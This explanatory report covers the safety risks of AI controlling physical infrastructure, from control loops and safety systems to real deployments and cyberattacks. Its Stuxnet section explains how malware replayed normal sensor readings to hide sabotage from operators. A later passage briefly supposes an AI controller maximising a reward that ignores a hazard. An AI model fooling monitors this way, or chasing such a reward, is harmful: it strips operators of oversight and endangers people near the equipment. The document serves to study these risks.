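# Safety risks of AI that controls physical infrastructure

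## What does it mean for AI to control physical equipment?

An AI controller is a learned system whose outputs change what physical equipment does. The equipment may be a valve, pump, cooling plant or car, and the outputs may reach it directly or through older control software. A wrong output can injure people, wreck the equipment or pollute the surroundings, even when every computer involved is working and none has been hacked.

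In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, one wrong command caused a driverless car to drag a pedestrian. A human-driven car had struck the pedestrian and thrown them into the path of the driverless car, which was operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), Cruise traced the command to a defect in its collision-detection subsystem and recalled all 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise said the car would have stayed where it was with the corrected version.

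### Safety, security and operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies, distinguishes safety from security. Safety means physical safety around systems that can harm people or property, such as those that run a dam, treat wastewater or direct road traffic. The formal definition is functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems operating correctly. A guard rail around a tank makes the tank safer but isn't part of functional safety, because it doesn't process signals or take actions. Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. This involves keeping information from people who should not have it, preventing improper changes to it, and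 keeping it available to those who need it. The Cruise crash was a safety failure, and nothing in the company's account of it suggests a security failure.

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical processes. NIST, the US standards institute, compares OT with office computing in its 2023 guide to OT security. Slow responses and reboots are usually acceptable in office systems. In OT, a late response may be as bad as a wrong one, and many processes run continuously, so operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office hardware lasts three to five years and OT hardware lasts 10 to 15 or longer, so a controller from 2012 may well still be running in 2026, perhaps on an operating system that its vendor no longer supports. Both the vendor and the plant's owner have to test software updates thoroughly before anyone installs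 them. OT also has different priorities from office computing, with human safety first and protection of the process second, and NIST rules out any security measure that impairs safety.

Developers of learned software expect to retrain and replace it often, but a plant's procedures are designed for programs that stay the same for years.

### A tank and its control loop

A hypothetical tank of hazardous liquid has vertical sides and a floor area of 50 m², and it overflows when the liquid is 4.0 m deep. Liquid flows out at 0.02 m³/s. An AI controller sets the inflow, which may be up to 0.10 m³/s in normal operation.

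Without AI, an ordinary control loop would control the level. A sensor measures the depth. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint (the target value) and calculates a correction. An actuator, here a motor on the inlet valve, carries out the correction. The sensor then measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result feeds back into the next command. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings regardless of the result, and in manual mode, a person controls it.

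The controller's rule is often proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e is the error, meaning the setpoint minus the measurement, the command u is

u = Kp × e + Ki × (the sum of e over time) + Kd × (the rate at which e is changing).

The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to where the error is heading. Engineers tune the three constants on site, and anyone can read them afterwards. A neural network doing the same job may contain millions of constants, none of which has this kind of meaning on its own.

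Control loops can also be nested. In the tank example, a slow outer loop could measure the level and set the target flow for a faster inner loop, which would then move the valve. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. Nesting allows a learned system to take over an outer loop while the conventional inner loop stays in place.

The inner loop usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. In the AJC newspaper report *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026), Georgia Tech researcher Saman Zonouz likens PLCs to tougher versions of the controller in a home thermostat. In a waterworks, a PLC might open or close valves when the water reaches a certain level, or dispense precise amounts of chlorine. Most PLCs repeat a fixed scan cycle in which they read all the inputs, run the program once, and write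 all the outputs. Engineers write the program on a separate computer, often test it in simulation, then load it into the PLC and tune it on site. After that, the PLC performs a largely fixed task until someone reprograms it.

A supervisory system sits above the PLCs. For equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a power grid, this is usually a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. It polls the remote devices at set intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and can send them new setpoints. A single site such as a refinery more often has a distributed control system, which coordinates many local controllers in much the same way. Operators monitor the process and change setpoints through a display called the human-machine interface.

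Hazardous processes often have one more layer, called a safety instrumented system, which engineers usually keep separate from the normal controls. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, which force the process into a safe state when a measurement passes a preset limit. This automatic action is called a safety trip. The tank would have a second level sensor, a separate logic unit and a separate shut-off valve on the inlet, so that a fault in the normal controls could not also disable the protection. Traditionally, no data link connected the two systems. Some newer designs let them communicate or even combine them in one product, which gives operators more information but removes some of the separation.

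A disaster with conventional automation shows why a second sensor is worth having. In December 2005, the level sensors at the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri failed to indicate that the reservoir was full, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials. Some had malfunctioned, and engineers had installed others in the wrong place or programmed them incorrectly. The last pump kept running until water had been pouring over the wall for six or seven minutes. The embankment gave way, and the flood injured five people.

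The safe state depends on the equipment and the situation, and it is not always "switched off". Shutting the inlet is safe for the tank, but cutting the cooling to a hot reactor may not be. Cruise had designed its car to make whichever manoeuvre would minimise risk after a collision. In many crashes the safest manoeuvre is to pull out of traffic, but in this one it was to stay still.

### The levels of a plant

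Engineers commonly arrange these parts using the Purdue model, whose numbered levels run from the physical process up to the company's offices. The table follows CISA's version, and its examples of AI include both established and potential uses.

| Level | What belongs there | On the tank | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve | Supplying data to train models |
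| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that moves the valve | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator displays | The screen that shows level and setpoint | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management, databases of past readings | The record of past levels | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
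| 4 and 5: enterprise | Office and business systems | Delivery orders | Language models and agents that improve workflow or analyse plant data |

CISA does not give the safety instrumented system its own row. Based on their function, the system's sensors and valves belong at level 0 and its logic belongs at level 1, but the system runs alongside the normal controls at those levels and is not controlled by level 2.

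A level describes where a computer sits and doesn't determine how much that computer can do. An AI on a server at level 3, or in a distant data centre, can control the inlet valve if the PLC accepts its setpoints.

### Kinds of AI

People in this field use the term "AI" loosely. CISA and its partners use it to cover some safety instrumented systems and ladder logic, the diagram-like language engineers have long used to program PLCs. Most of the new difficulty comes from software that learns its behaviour from data, and three kinds of this software matter for equipment.

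Predictive models estimate a quantity from past records. One might predict a tank's level ten minutes ahead, or when a pump will fail. A predictive model does not move equipment by itself, but it becomes part of a controller when other software uses it to forecast the results of many possible commands and picks the command with the best forecast.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of the process, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to maximise the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less. Designers of a policy for the tank might reward a steady supply and penalise a high level. They would train it mostly in a simulator, because trial and error on the real tank could overfill it. The trained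 policy is itself a controller that takes in measurements and outputs commands.

A language-model agent is a large language model that reads data and takes actions through software tools. To control the tank, it could read the alarm list, a maintenance note and tomorrow's delivery schedule, then call a tool that writes a new setpoint. A PID loop cannot use a maintenance note. However, developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same input may produce different actions. The model can also fabricate plausible but false readings. CISA and its partners wrote in December 2025 that, for reasons of reliability, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

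### Four degrees of authority

For people near the equipment, the kind of AI may matter less than what its output can affect. An AI may be authorized to advise an operator, change setpoints, drive actuators directly, or write and change the control logic.

An advisory AI shows a recommendation on a screen, and a valve moves only if a person acts on it. CISA calls such systems "passive" and advises feeding their recommendations into the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. How well this protects the plant depends on how carefully the person checks each recommendation. An operator who has accepted the last thousand may accept the next one without much thought.

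An AI with authority over setpoints chooses the target level or flow, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) moves the valve to meet it. Because the PLC sits between the AI and the equipment, engineers can program it to reject any target outside a fixed range. The PLC will still act on a target that is within the range but wrong for current conditions.

An AI that drives an actuator directly sets the position of a valve, for example, and updates it every control cycle. No conventional control loop smooths or limits the command unless engineers add one. Timing is also critical, because the valve stays where it was if the model takes too long to compute. CISA and its partners urge caution with all "active" AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

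The last kind of authority, over the control logic, is newer. In *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent a written description of a sorting line. The agent wrote the control program, installed it on a small computer and ran it, and later modified it when the task changed to sorting several types of product by camera. Nobody intervened after submitting the prompt. However, three coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can turn a written description into a running program, but not how well it would perform with heavy, moving equipment.

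Liu and colleagues argue that this arrangement is safer than letting AI control equipment in real time, because a deterministic program still governs the actuators and engineers can check it before it runs. Such a program is more predictable, but any mistake in it will recur every time, and they list the correctness and timing of AI-written control programs among the major unsolved problems. They suggest translating each program into a mathematical model of its states and clocks, and proving properties of that model before the program goes live. An AI that can rewrite the tank's PLC program can also rewrite the range check that was supposed to reject bad setpoints. Whether it could also reach the safety trip depends on how separate the plant's designers have kept the safety instrumented system.

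How closely people supervise an AI is separate from how much it can change. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four arrangements for critical infrastructure: the AI runs without routine human involvement, a person watches it and can override it, a person must approve each important action beforehand, or people set the goals and limits within which it works. An AI that controls the tank's inlet valve could run under any of them. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave millisecond balancing of a power grid to the AI, because no human is fast enough, but would require human approval for restoring service after a failure, because an error could do major harm.

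## Where does AI already run equipment, and how much may it change?

AI controllers already adjust the cooling in data centres, the valves on a distillation column in Japan and part of a gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Each controls a limited part of its site, and the owners have kept conventional controls or safety systems in place. At other plants, AI only gives advice. Most public information about these systems, including nearly all the figures for energy savings, comes from the companies that built or bought them.

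### Advice at Evonik's plants

Evonik Oxeno, a business of the German chemical company Evonik, uses AI to advise operators at plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The plants process C4 chemicals (hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms). When the feedstock changes, the AI recommends new operating conditions within seconds, the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported in November 2026. A conventional simulation is too slow for this, so Evonik ran more than a million simulations in advance and built its models from the results. The models also contain equations for the chemistry and heat of the process.

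The AI can't send commands to any equipment. In Evonik's published method, operators review each recommendation and make the adjustment themselves. Evonik's researchers measured steam use on a column that separates 1-butene from other C4 chemicals, and found that daily use fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on the models in late 2024. The product stayed within its specification. Part of the drop in steam use may have had other causes.

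Evonik is developing a way to send the AI's results to the plant control systems automatically. This would remove operators from the step that currently protects the plant. The company is more cautious in Singapore, where it began a pilot with the software company Imubit in 2026. Evonik's head of production described that pilot as a test of "decision support" in GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026).

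### Cooling in data centres

Within two years, Google's AI for data-centre cooling went from recommending actions to controlling equipment directly. In 2016, it recommended ways to save energy, and operators carried them out. The operators found this took too much effort and asked whether they could get the savings without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced the earlier one. Every five minutes, the AI collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The AI picks the combination predicted to use the least energy within its safety constraints, then sends the commands from the cloud to the data centre.

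The AI's own software checks its commands against a list of constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system checks them against a separate list before carrying them out. The AI also discards actions when it has low confidence in its prediction. Operators can switch from AI control to the conventional rules at any time. Google at first restricted the AI to a narrow range of operating conditions, giving up some savings for safety. By Google's own measurements, the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later.

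Google was still using AI to control data center cooling in early 2025. In *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a Google podcast recorded around that time, engineer Peter Pellerzi described the AI turning down a chiller and speeding up fans and pumps because of the weather forecast for two hours later. He recalled savings of 15% to 40% but was unsure of the numbers. The consultancy Uptime Institute warned in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would save.

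The published description of Google's system fits a predictive model combined with a search for the best action, although the system is often cited as an example of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source. The survey does count later experiments that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane ran on two commercial buildings. In those experiments, the AI chose setpoints for the existing controllers and handed control back to the building's usual rules when none of its possible actions was safe. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports that energy use fell by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

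Newer data centres cool their chips with liquid, and the chips can heat up within seconds when a large computing job starts. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI for cooling, said conventional PID control responds three to five minutes late because the coolant warms slowly. Its reinforcement-learning agent instead monitors the power going to the computers and sends new setpoints to the coolant unit before the heat arrives. Phaidra reported that temperature overshoots were 75% to 80% smaller than with well-tuned PID control in tests that included equipment at the cloud company CoreWeave. CoreWeave is now extending the agent to the rest of its liquid-cooled equipment.

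A vendor can give its AI very different authority at different sites. *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* (Salivio, October 2026) reported that another Phaidra product, Prism, would be read-only at the data-centre company Aligned. Prism analyses readings and answers operators' questions but can't change the cooling.

Independent analysis of these systems is scarcer than vendors' announcements. In *The intelligent loop*, an Uptime Institute analysis, Talib (2025) listed Google and Meta among the companies with AI-based optimisation in live use, and noted that nobody was yet using large language models for this kind of cooling control. She warned that faulty sensors or poor tuning could make the cooling unstable, and that operators might lose track of what an opaque model was doing. She also asked whether a plant should be able to run safely, if less efficiently, without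 its AI. Google's design allows for this by keeping the conventional rules as a backup.

### Two valves at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented case of AI moving valves in a chemical plant is at Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned it until ENEOS Materials took it over in April 2022. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and changes in the weather disturbed both. Neither PID control nor advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to give setpoints to PID loops, could manage this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

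The automation company Yokogawa and the plant's owner gave that job to a reinforcement-learning system. Unlike the cooling agents that choose setpoints, it determines the valve settings themselves. The companies introduced it in stages between August 2020 and March 2023:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and the AI learned in it by trial and error. A Yokogawa executive wrote in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that it needed about 30 learning trials.
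2. The engineers tested the trained model against a year of past plant data, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. They then ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's distributed control system. A March 2021 document from FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster management agency, describes the system at this advisory stage, with people making the final decision.
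4. The AI controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies had set a target of at least 30 days, and the run ended when the plant shut down for planned maintenance.
5. A revised model started in April 2022 and ran for almost a year. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the AI for routine use.

Several protections stayed outside the AI's control. Fixed rules limited its commands. The existing alarms remained active, as did the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met. Yokogawa (2022) also listed emergency shutdown and fire protection systems that worked alongside the control system, and a plan for AI malfunctions. Operators could switch the AI off and return to normal control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a 2026 conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", as reported in Control Global's *How ENEOS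 put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

Sakura said that nobody had to take over manually during the 35 days and that all the product met its specification. A plant employee interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* remembered several phone calls from nervous operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The employee said the operators have since become comfortable with letting the AI run the valves. Thirty-five days is far too short to show how often a rare, dangerous failure would occur.

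The year-long run tested the AI in a wider range of conditions, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40°C between summer and winter. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level in the column. Under manual control, people adjusted two valves by hand, so the 40% figure would not apply to a process that PID control already handles well.

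Yokogawa checked the model against the Japanese government's guidelines on AI reliability, one of its executives said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023). According to Yokogawa's account of the project, a manager from each company had served on the committee that wrote guidelines on this subject for the industry ministry, so the check was not fully independent.

In an account that Control Global published with sponsorship from Yokogawa, Sakura said that by 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years without problems caused by the model. ENEOS Materials has kept the AI's task narrow, and Sakura advises against replacing conventional control where it already works. At the time of the Yokogawa interview, the AI kept the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff hoped to reduce this to 2%.

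A sister company, ENEOS Corporation, uses AI on a larger scale at its Kawasaki refinery. It developed the system with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, and the two tested it for two days on a butadiene unit (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant*, 2021). ENEOS (2023) reported that the AI had run that unit continuously since January 2023. According to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the company has since put AI into regular operation on a second unit, with 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor.

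According to FDMA's document, the ENEOS and Preferred Networks system is designed to send its outputs directly to the plant. Those outputs have to stay within a safe range, and separate interlocks can still shut equipment down. The designers also wanted the AI to warn people when conditions differed from those in its training data, and set a goal of limiting how often it classified unfamiliar conditions as familiar.

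### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa later used the same learning method at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several AI agents there control the removal of acid gases, mainly hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. The process washes the gas with a liquid called amine, then uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Hydrogen sulphide is highly poisonous, so safeguards matter more here than in an ordinary cooling plant.

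Yokogawa (2025) said it trained and evaluated the agents in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core of the process. It connected them to the plant's existing control system to use that system's safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reported that the rollout covered one subsection at a time and left the interlocks intact.

In October 2025, while a detailed evaluation was still under way, Yokogawa reported that amine and steam use had fallen by 10% to 15% and electricity use by around 5%. It also reported far fewer manual interventions by operators, but gave no number. Neither account states how many agents there are, which valves each one controls, or how Yokogawa tested for agents working against each other. Such conflicts could not arise with the single AI at Yokkaichi.

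### Industrial agents announced in 2026

Vendors now use "agent" for products with much less authority than the ones at Fadhili. In 2026, the US automation company Emerson announced five agents for power and water plants. As Automation World described them, one guides operators through control sequences and another picks out the most important alarms when hundreds go off at once. The other three predict equipment failures, look for the causes of problems and find control loops that perform badly. Emerson uses "autonomously" to describe how the agents monitor and analyze. They recommend actions, and plant staff decide what to do.

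Schneider Electric, another automation company, may go further. In October 2026, Chemical Processing reported that Schneider had announced a project with NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to develop agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions". The planned uses include monitoring control systems, cybersecurity and saving energy. People would keep control of "critical decisions", but the report doesn't specify which decisions are critical or what an agent could do without approval. Corrective actions could include restarting a monitoring program or changing a pump's setpoint, but only the second would directly affect the process. The project builds on a Schneider system that a Chilean paper company has used for three years, but that system only monitors the health of the plant's controls.

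### Electricity grids and waterworks

Most documented uses of AI in electricity and water, such as Emerson's agents, are advisory. In a 2026 article in POWER, Gerhard Koch of Siemens Energy described software that forecasts wind and solar output and helps operators decide which power sources to run. He argued that human operators should keep final authority because a process plant can't tolerate software that gives a slightly different answer each time.

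These examples don't include a learned system that switches equipment on a public grid or sets the chemical dose in drinking water. Some utilities may use one without having announced it. Conventional automation already does both jobs, so an automated waterworks doesn't necessarily use AI.

Koch also described Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields off Norway where Aker BP plans to start production in 2027. Two of its three platforms will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP wants to eventually start the whole site with one button. For now, the AI the companies are developing would give recommendations to planners and operators. Koch called fully autonomous operation a long-term vision.

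### What the companies have not published

The companies report energy savings in far more detail than safety performance. They reported zero manual takeovers at Yokkaichi during the first 35 days, but have published no comparable count for the four years since. The accounts of Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Google's cooling contain no record of near misses or of how often fixed limits blocked a command from the AI.

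Without these numbers, it is hard to tell how much of a good record is due to the AI. A controller could run for four years without an accident even if operators or interlocks corrected it every week. An engineer would need to know how often the AI was corrected before loosening its limits or using it where an error could release poisonous gas.

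## How does a harmful command differ from a data breach?

In a data breach, someone sees or copies information without authorization. A harmful command makes equipment do something dangerous, such as opening a valve or running a pump for too long. It may come from an intruder, an operator who makes a mistake or an AI controller, and the equipment responds the same way to all of them. The best-documented cases involve ordinary automation and human error, not AI.

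### Damage that a backup cannot repair

An organisation can usually restore its computers after an attack, even if this takes weeks. In March 2026, ransomware disabled the SCADA system at a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, according to The National Law Review's *Water Treatment Facility Downed with Ransomware Attack*. Operators read gauges by hand for 16 hours, and the city needed more than two weeks to set up a new server. The attack did not affect the water supply or water quality.

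Broken equipment is harder to restore than data. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who switched valves in an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system to manual and fixed them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The new compressors did not match the old ones, so engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. A backup of the controller's settings could have reset the valves but not repaired the compressors.

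Nobody can recover poisonous gas once it has dispersed. On 10 October 2024, maintenance workers at the PEMEX refinery in Deer Park, Texas, opened the wrong pipe and released about 27,000 pounds (12 tonnes) of hydrogen sulphide. Two people died, according to *March Public Meeting* (2026), a presentation by the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents.

Some data harm is permanent too, because nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. But a leak usually hurts someone only after another person misuses the information, which leaves some chance to prevent the injury, whereas the gas at Deer Park could kill without any further human action.

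### Harm can outrun investigation

At Deer Park, alarms in the affected unit went off four minutes after the release began, and the sitewide alarm sounded after 12 minutes. Emergency responders stopped the leak after about an hour. The Chemical Safety Board published its final report on the cause 16 months later.

The time available to respond depends on the process. Suppose the hypothetical tank's AI controller wrongly raises the inflow to 0.10 m³/s while 0.02 m³/s flows out. The tank gains 0.08 m³ per second over a floor area of 50 m², so the level rises by 1.6 mm per second. If it starts at 3.0 m, the tank overflows in just over ten minutes. Finding out why the AI made the mistake could take weeks. A safety trip is useful here because it works without a diagnosis.

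### The people hurt may be strangers to the operator

People affected by a data breach have usually given their details to the organisation or one of its partners, although data brokers also hold records on people who have never dealt with them. Physical harm depends on where people are. One of the two people who died at Deer Park was a contractor working 250 feet (76 metres) downwind of the leak, and officials in two neighbouring cities told residents to stay indoors for several hours. Those residents were at risk whether or not they were customers of the refinery. Similarly, the pedestrian in San Francisco was not a Cruise passenger.

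People endangered by a harmful command are harder to warn than people affected by a data breach. A company can write to everyone in a stolen customer database, but a refinery has no list of everyone downwind of a leak.

### A valid command can still be harmful

Access control checks who is sending a command and whether that person or program has permission to send it. The receiving device may also check the command's format and range. None of these checks depends on what the process is doing at that moment. The same command from the same authorized sender, such as setting the tank's inflow to 0.10 m³/s, can be harmless when the liquid is 1 m deep and dangerous when it is 3.9 m deep.

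In January 2024, hackers made a water tower overflow in Muleshoe, Texas, a town of about 5,000 people. According to the engineering website Practical Engineering, they changed a setpoint on a booster pump, and the pump kept running after the tower was full. According to the Kyiv Independent's *How the Kremlin drafted Russia's hackers to attack the West*, they instead disabled the sensor that signalled a full tank. City officials blamed a vendor's remote log-in system. If so, the hackers used a route meant for legitimate work, and the controls accepted their changes as they would have accepted the vendor's.

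The Rural Blog (2024) reported that a resident driving past saw the overflow and alerted the police. Officials then shut the system down and ran it by hand. *Small Texas town foiled Russian hacker group that attacked its water systems* (Miller, 2024) reported the city manager's statement that the attack had not affected disinfection or endangered the public. Muleshoe and nearby Abernathy together lost tens of thousands of gallons of water.

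The hackers posted a video of themselves changing values on the operator displays, apparently at random. The US Treasury later said that only a lack of technical skill had kept their group, the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, from causing major damage, according to The Record's *US sanctions two members of Russian ‘Cyber Army’ hacktivist group*. Its later attacks may have been more dangerous. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced an indictment alleging that the group had triggered an ammonia leak at a Los Angeles meat plant in November 2024. The defendant in custody pleaded not guilty.

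### Stuxnet and false normal readings

Operators can correct a bad command only if they can see its effects. Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, could hide those effects. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses two routines in the malware for damaging the plant's thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges.

The earlier routine raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop to the controller's legitimate program and the control-room screens. Any software alarms that relied on these values would also have received normal readings. Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out. Separate pressure controllers should have opened exhaust valves to relieve the pressure, but Langner thinks the malware changed the calibration of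 their sensors so that any pressure registered as normal.

Stuxnet's later routine raised the speed of the centrifuges from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then brought them back up to speed. The routine suspended the controller's normal program, which updated the speed readings, so any screen that showed those readings would have kept displaying the last normal values. Many accounts say incorrectly that this routine replayed recorded values. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection.

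Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem in late 2009 or January 2010 that affected at least 11 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges). But up to 10% of the plant's centrifuges failed in an ordinary year, and Langner warns that the problems reported in 2009 could have had another cause. He believes the attackers wanted to make the centrifuges wear out early without revealing the cause.

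### Switching off can be dangerous

Disconnecting an office laptop infected with malware is usually a safe first step, but industrial equipment can't always stop so abruptly. The Eurasia Review opinion article *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* gives pumps, furnaces and railways as examples of equipment that may have to keep operating when a security service fails. It recommends cutting off remote access while keeping the local control loop and safety functions running.

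The valves at Natanz show how a protective action can become a hazard. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the plant's protection system isolated it by closing the valves around it. This was safe for one centrifuge, but closing the valves on many in the same group raised the pressure in those still running. Stuxnet's earlier routine used the same valves to cause damage.

Locking down access can also keep out the people who need to respond. At the Israeli food plant, the intruder changed the central controller's credentials, so the operators could no longer manage the system.

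### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The Muleshoe attack was a failure of integrity, since someone had improperly changed either the setpoint or the sensor. The pump was available throughout, and the tower overflowed because the pump kept running. Office security teams often rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. Muleshoe shows why it is too simple to say, as people sometimes do, that OT reverses this order and puts availability first.

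In other cases, availability matters most. During attacks on water systems in Minnesota in July 2026, the city of Braham lost its computerised controls, and its well and treatment plant shut down until operators restored service. Safety comes before confidentiality, integrity and availability, so engineers need to start from the physical hazard and work out which of the three, if lost, could hurt someone.

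Confidentiality still matters because attackers can use stolen plans to cause physical harm. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Dragos found several groups studying control loops and stealing configuration files and alarm data. Help Net Security noted that sending a command to an industrial controller is easy, but few attackers know which command will destroy a particular machine. A data breach can give them some of that knowledge.

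### How often does this happen?

In *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They included only publicly known, deliberate attacks on industry, buildings, transport and infrastructure. They counted injuries and broken equipment as physical consequences, but also delayed production, even if the attack reached only office computers. The total therefore includes both an attack that opened floodgates at a Norwegian dam and one that closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for more than a month. Fewer than 57 of the attacks must have made equipment behave dangerously, but most public reports in 2025 gave too little detail to say how many did.

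Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells OT protection, and he and his co-authors consider their total an underestimate. *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (Peterson, 2026) examined the same data and called the number of incidents "very small". Ransomware accounted for 23 of the 57 incidents. Attacks by states and politically motivated hackers doubled, but only from 7 to 14.

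The attacks in Minnesota happened too late to be included in this count. They targeted more than 30 water systems in two days, and Michigan later disclosed attacks on nine more, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. Most of the affected utilities kept running by switching to manual control, and officials reported no contamination.

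Ordinary accidents are much more common. The Chemical Safety Board requires US companies to report a chemical release only if it causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage. Companies reported 609 such releases between March 2020 and February 2026, or about eight a month, and 92 of these releases killed someone. The average rose to 13 a month in spring 2026, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*.

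The two counts cover different things, so their ratio would be meaningless. Still, serious chemical releases in one country outnumber all recorded attacks worldwide, even though an attack counts if it only delays production. Neither count shows how often AI controllers cause harm. Ginter and colleagues exclude errors and software failures, so their total would not include an accident caused by an AI's own mistake.

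### Is this just cybersecurity with higher stakes?

For deliberate attacks, this view is largely right. In Norway and at a small Polish hydroelectric plant, hackers reached control systems that were exposed to the internet. Removing those connections would have closed the route they used, just as it would in an office. Physical protections cannot replace this work, because intruders can attack the protections too, as Stuxnet did at Natanz and the Triton malware later did elsewhere.

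The view fails when there is no intruder. At Deer Park, the refinery had given the workers a permit to remove 15 blinds, which are plates that block off pipes. After removing 13, they came to two identical pipes 5 feet (1.5 metres) apart. They did not see the correct pipe's tag, which was hanging on a railing above, so they opened the other pipe and released the gas. The workers were authorised to do the job, so stronger passwords would not have helped. Nor would they have helped with the badly installed sensors at Taum Sauk or the software that made Cruise's car pull over.

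Preventing these failures requires checking the action against the state of the equipment, no matter who ordered it. At Muleshoe, a separate float switch that cut power to the pump when the tower was full could have prevented the overflow. It would work equally well against a hacker, a vendor's typing mistake or an AI controller that had misjudged the water level.

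## How does an AI controller cause harm when nobody attacks it?

An AI controller can cause harm without an attacker if it meets conditions that weren't in its training, maximises a reward that doesn't account for a hazard, or acts on a wrong or late reading. Conventional controllers share most of these weaknesses, but engineers can more often calculate in advance how those controllers will respond. Language models also make errors of their own, such as inventing readings. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, because few owners would let a controller fail on a working plant.

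### Conditions missing from the training

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in an AI's training and those it meets in use. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a reinforcement-learning system that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the system.

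A conventional controller may also perform poorly in new conditions, but its formula still applies. Suppose the level in a tank is above the setpoint. The proportional term of a PID loop reduces the inflow whether the liquid is 3.1 m or 3.9 m deep. A neural network trained in a simulator where the level never passed 3.5 m would be extrapolating at 3.9 m, and nothing in its training guarantees that it would close the valve.

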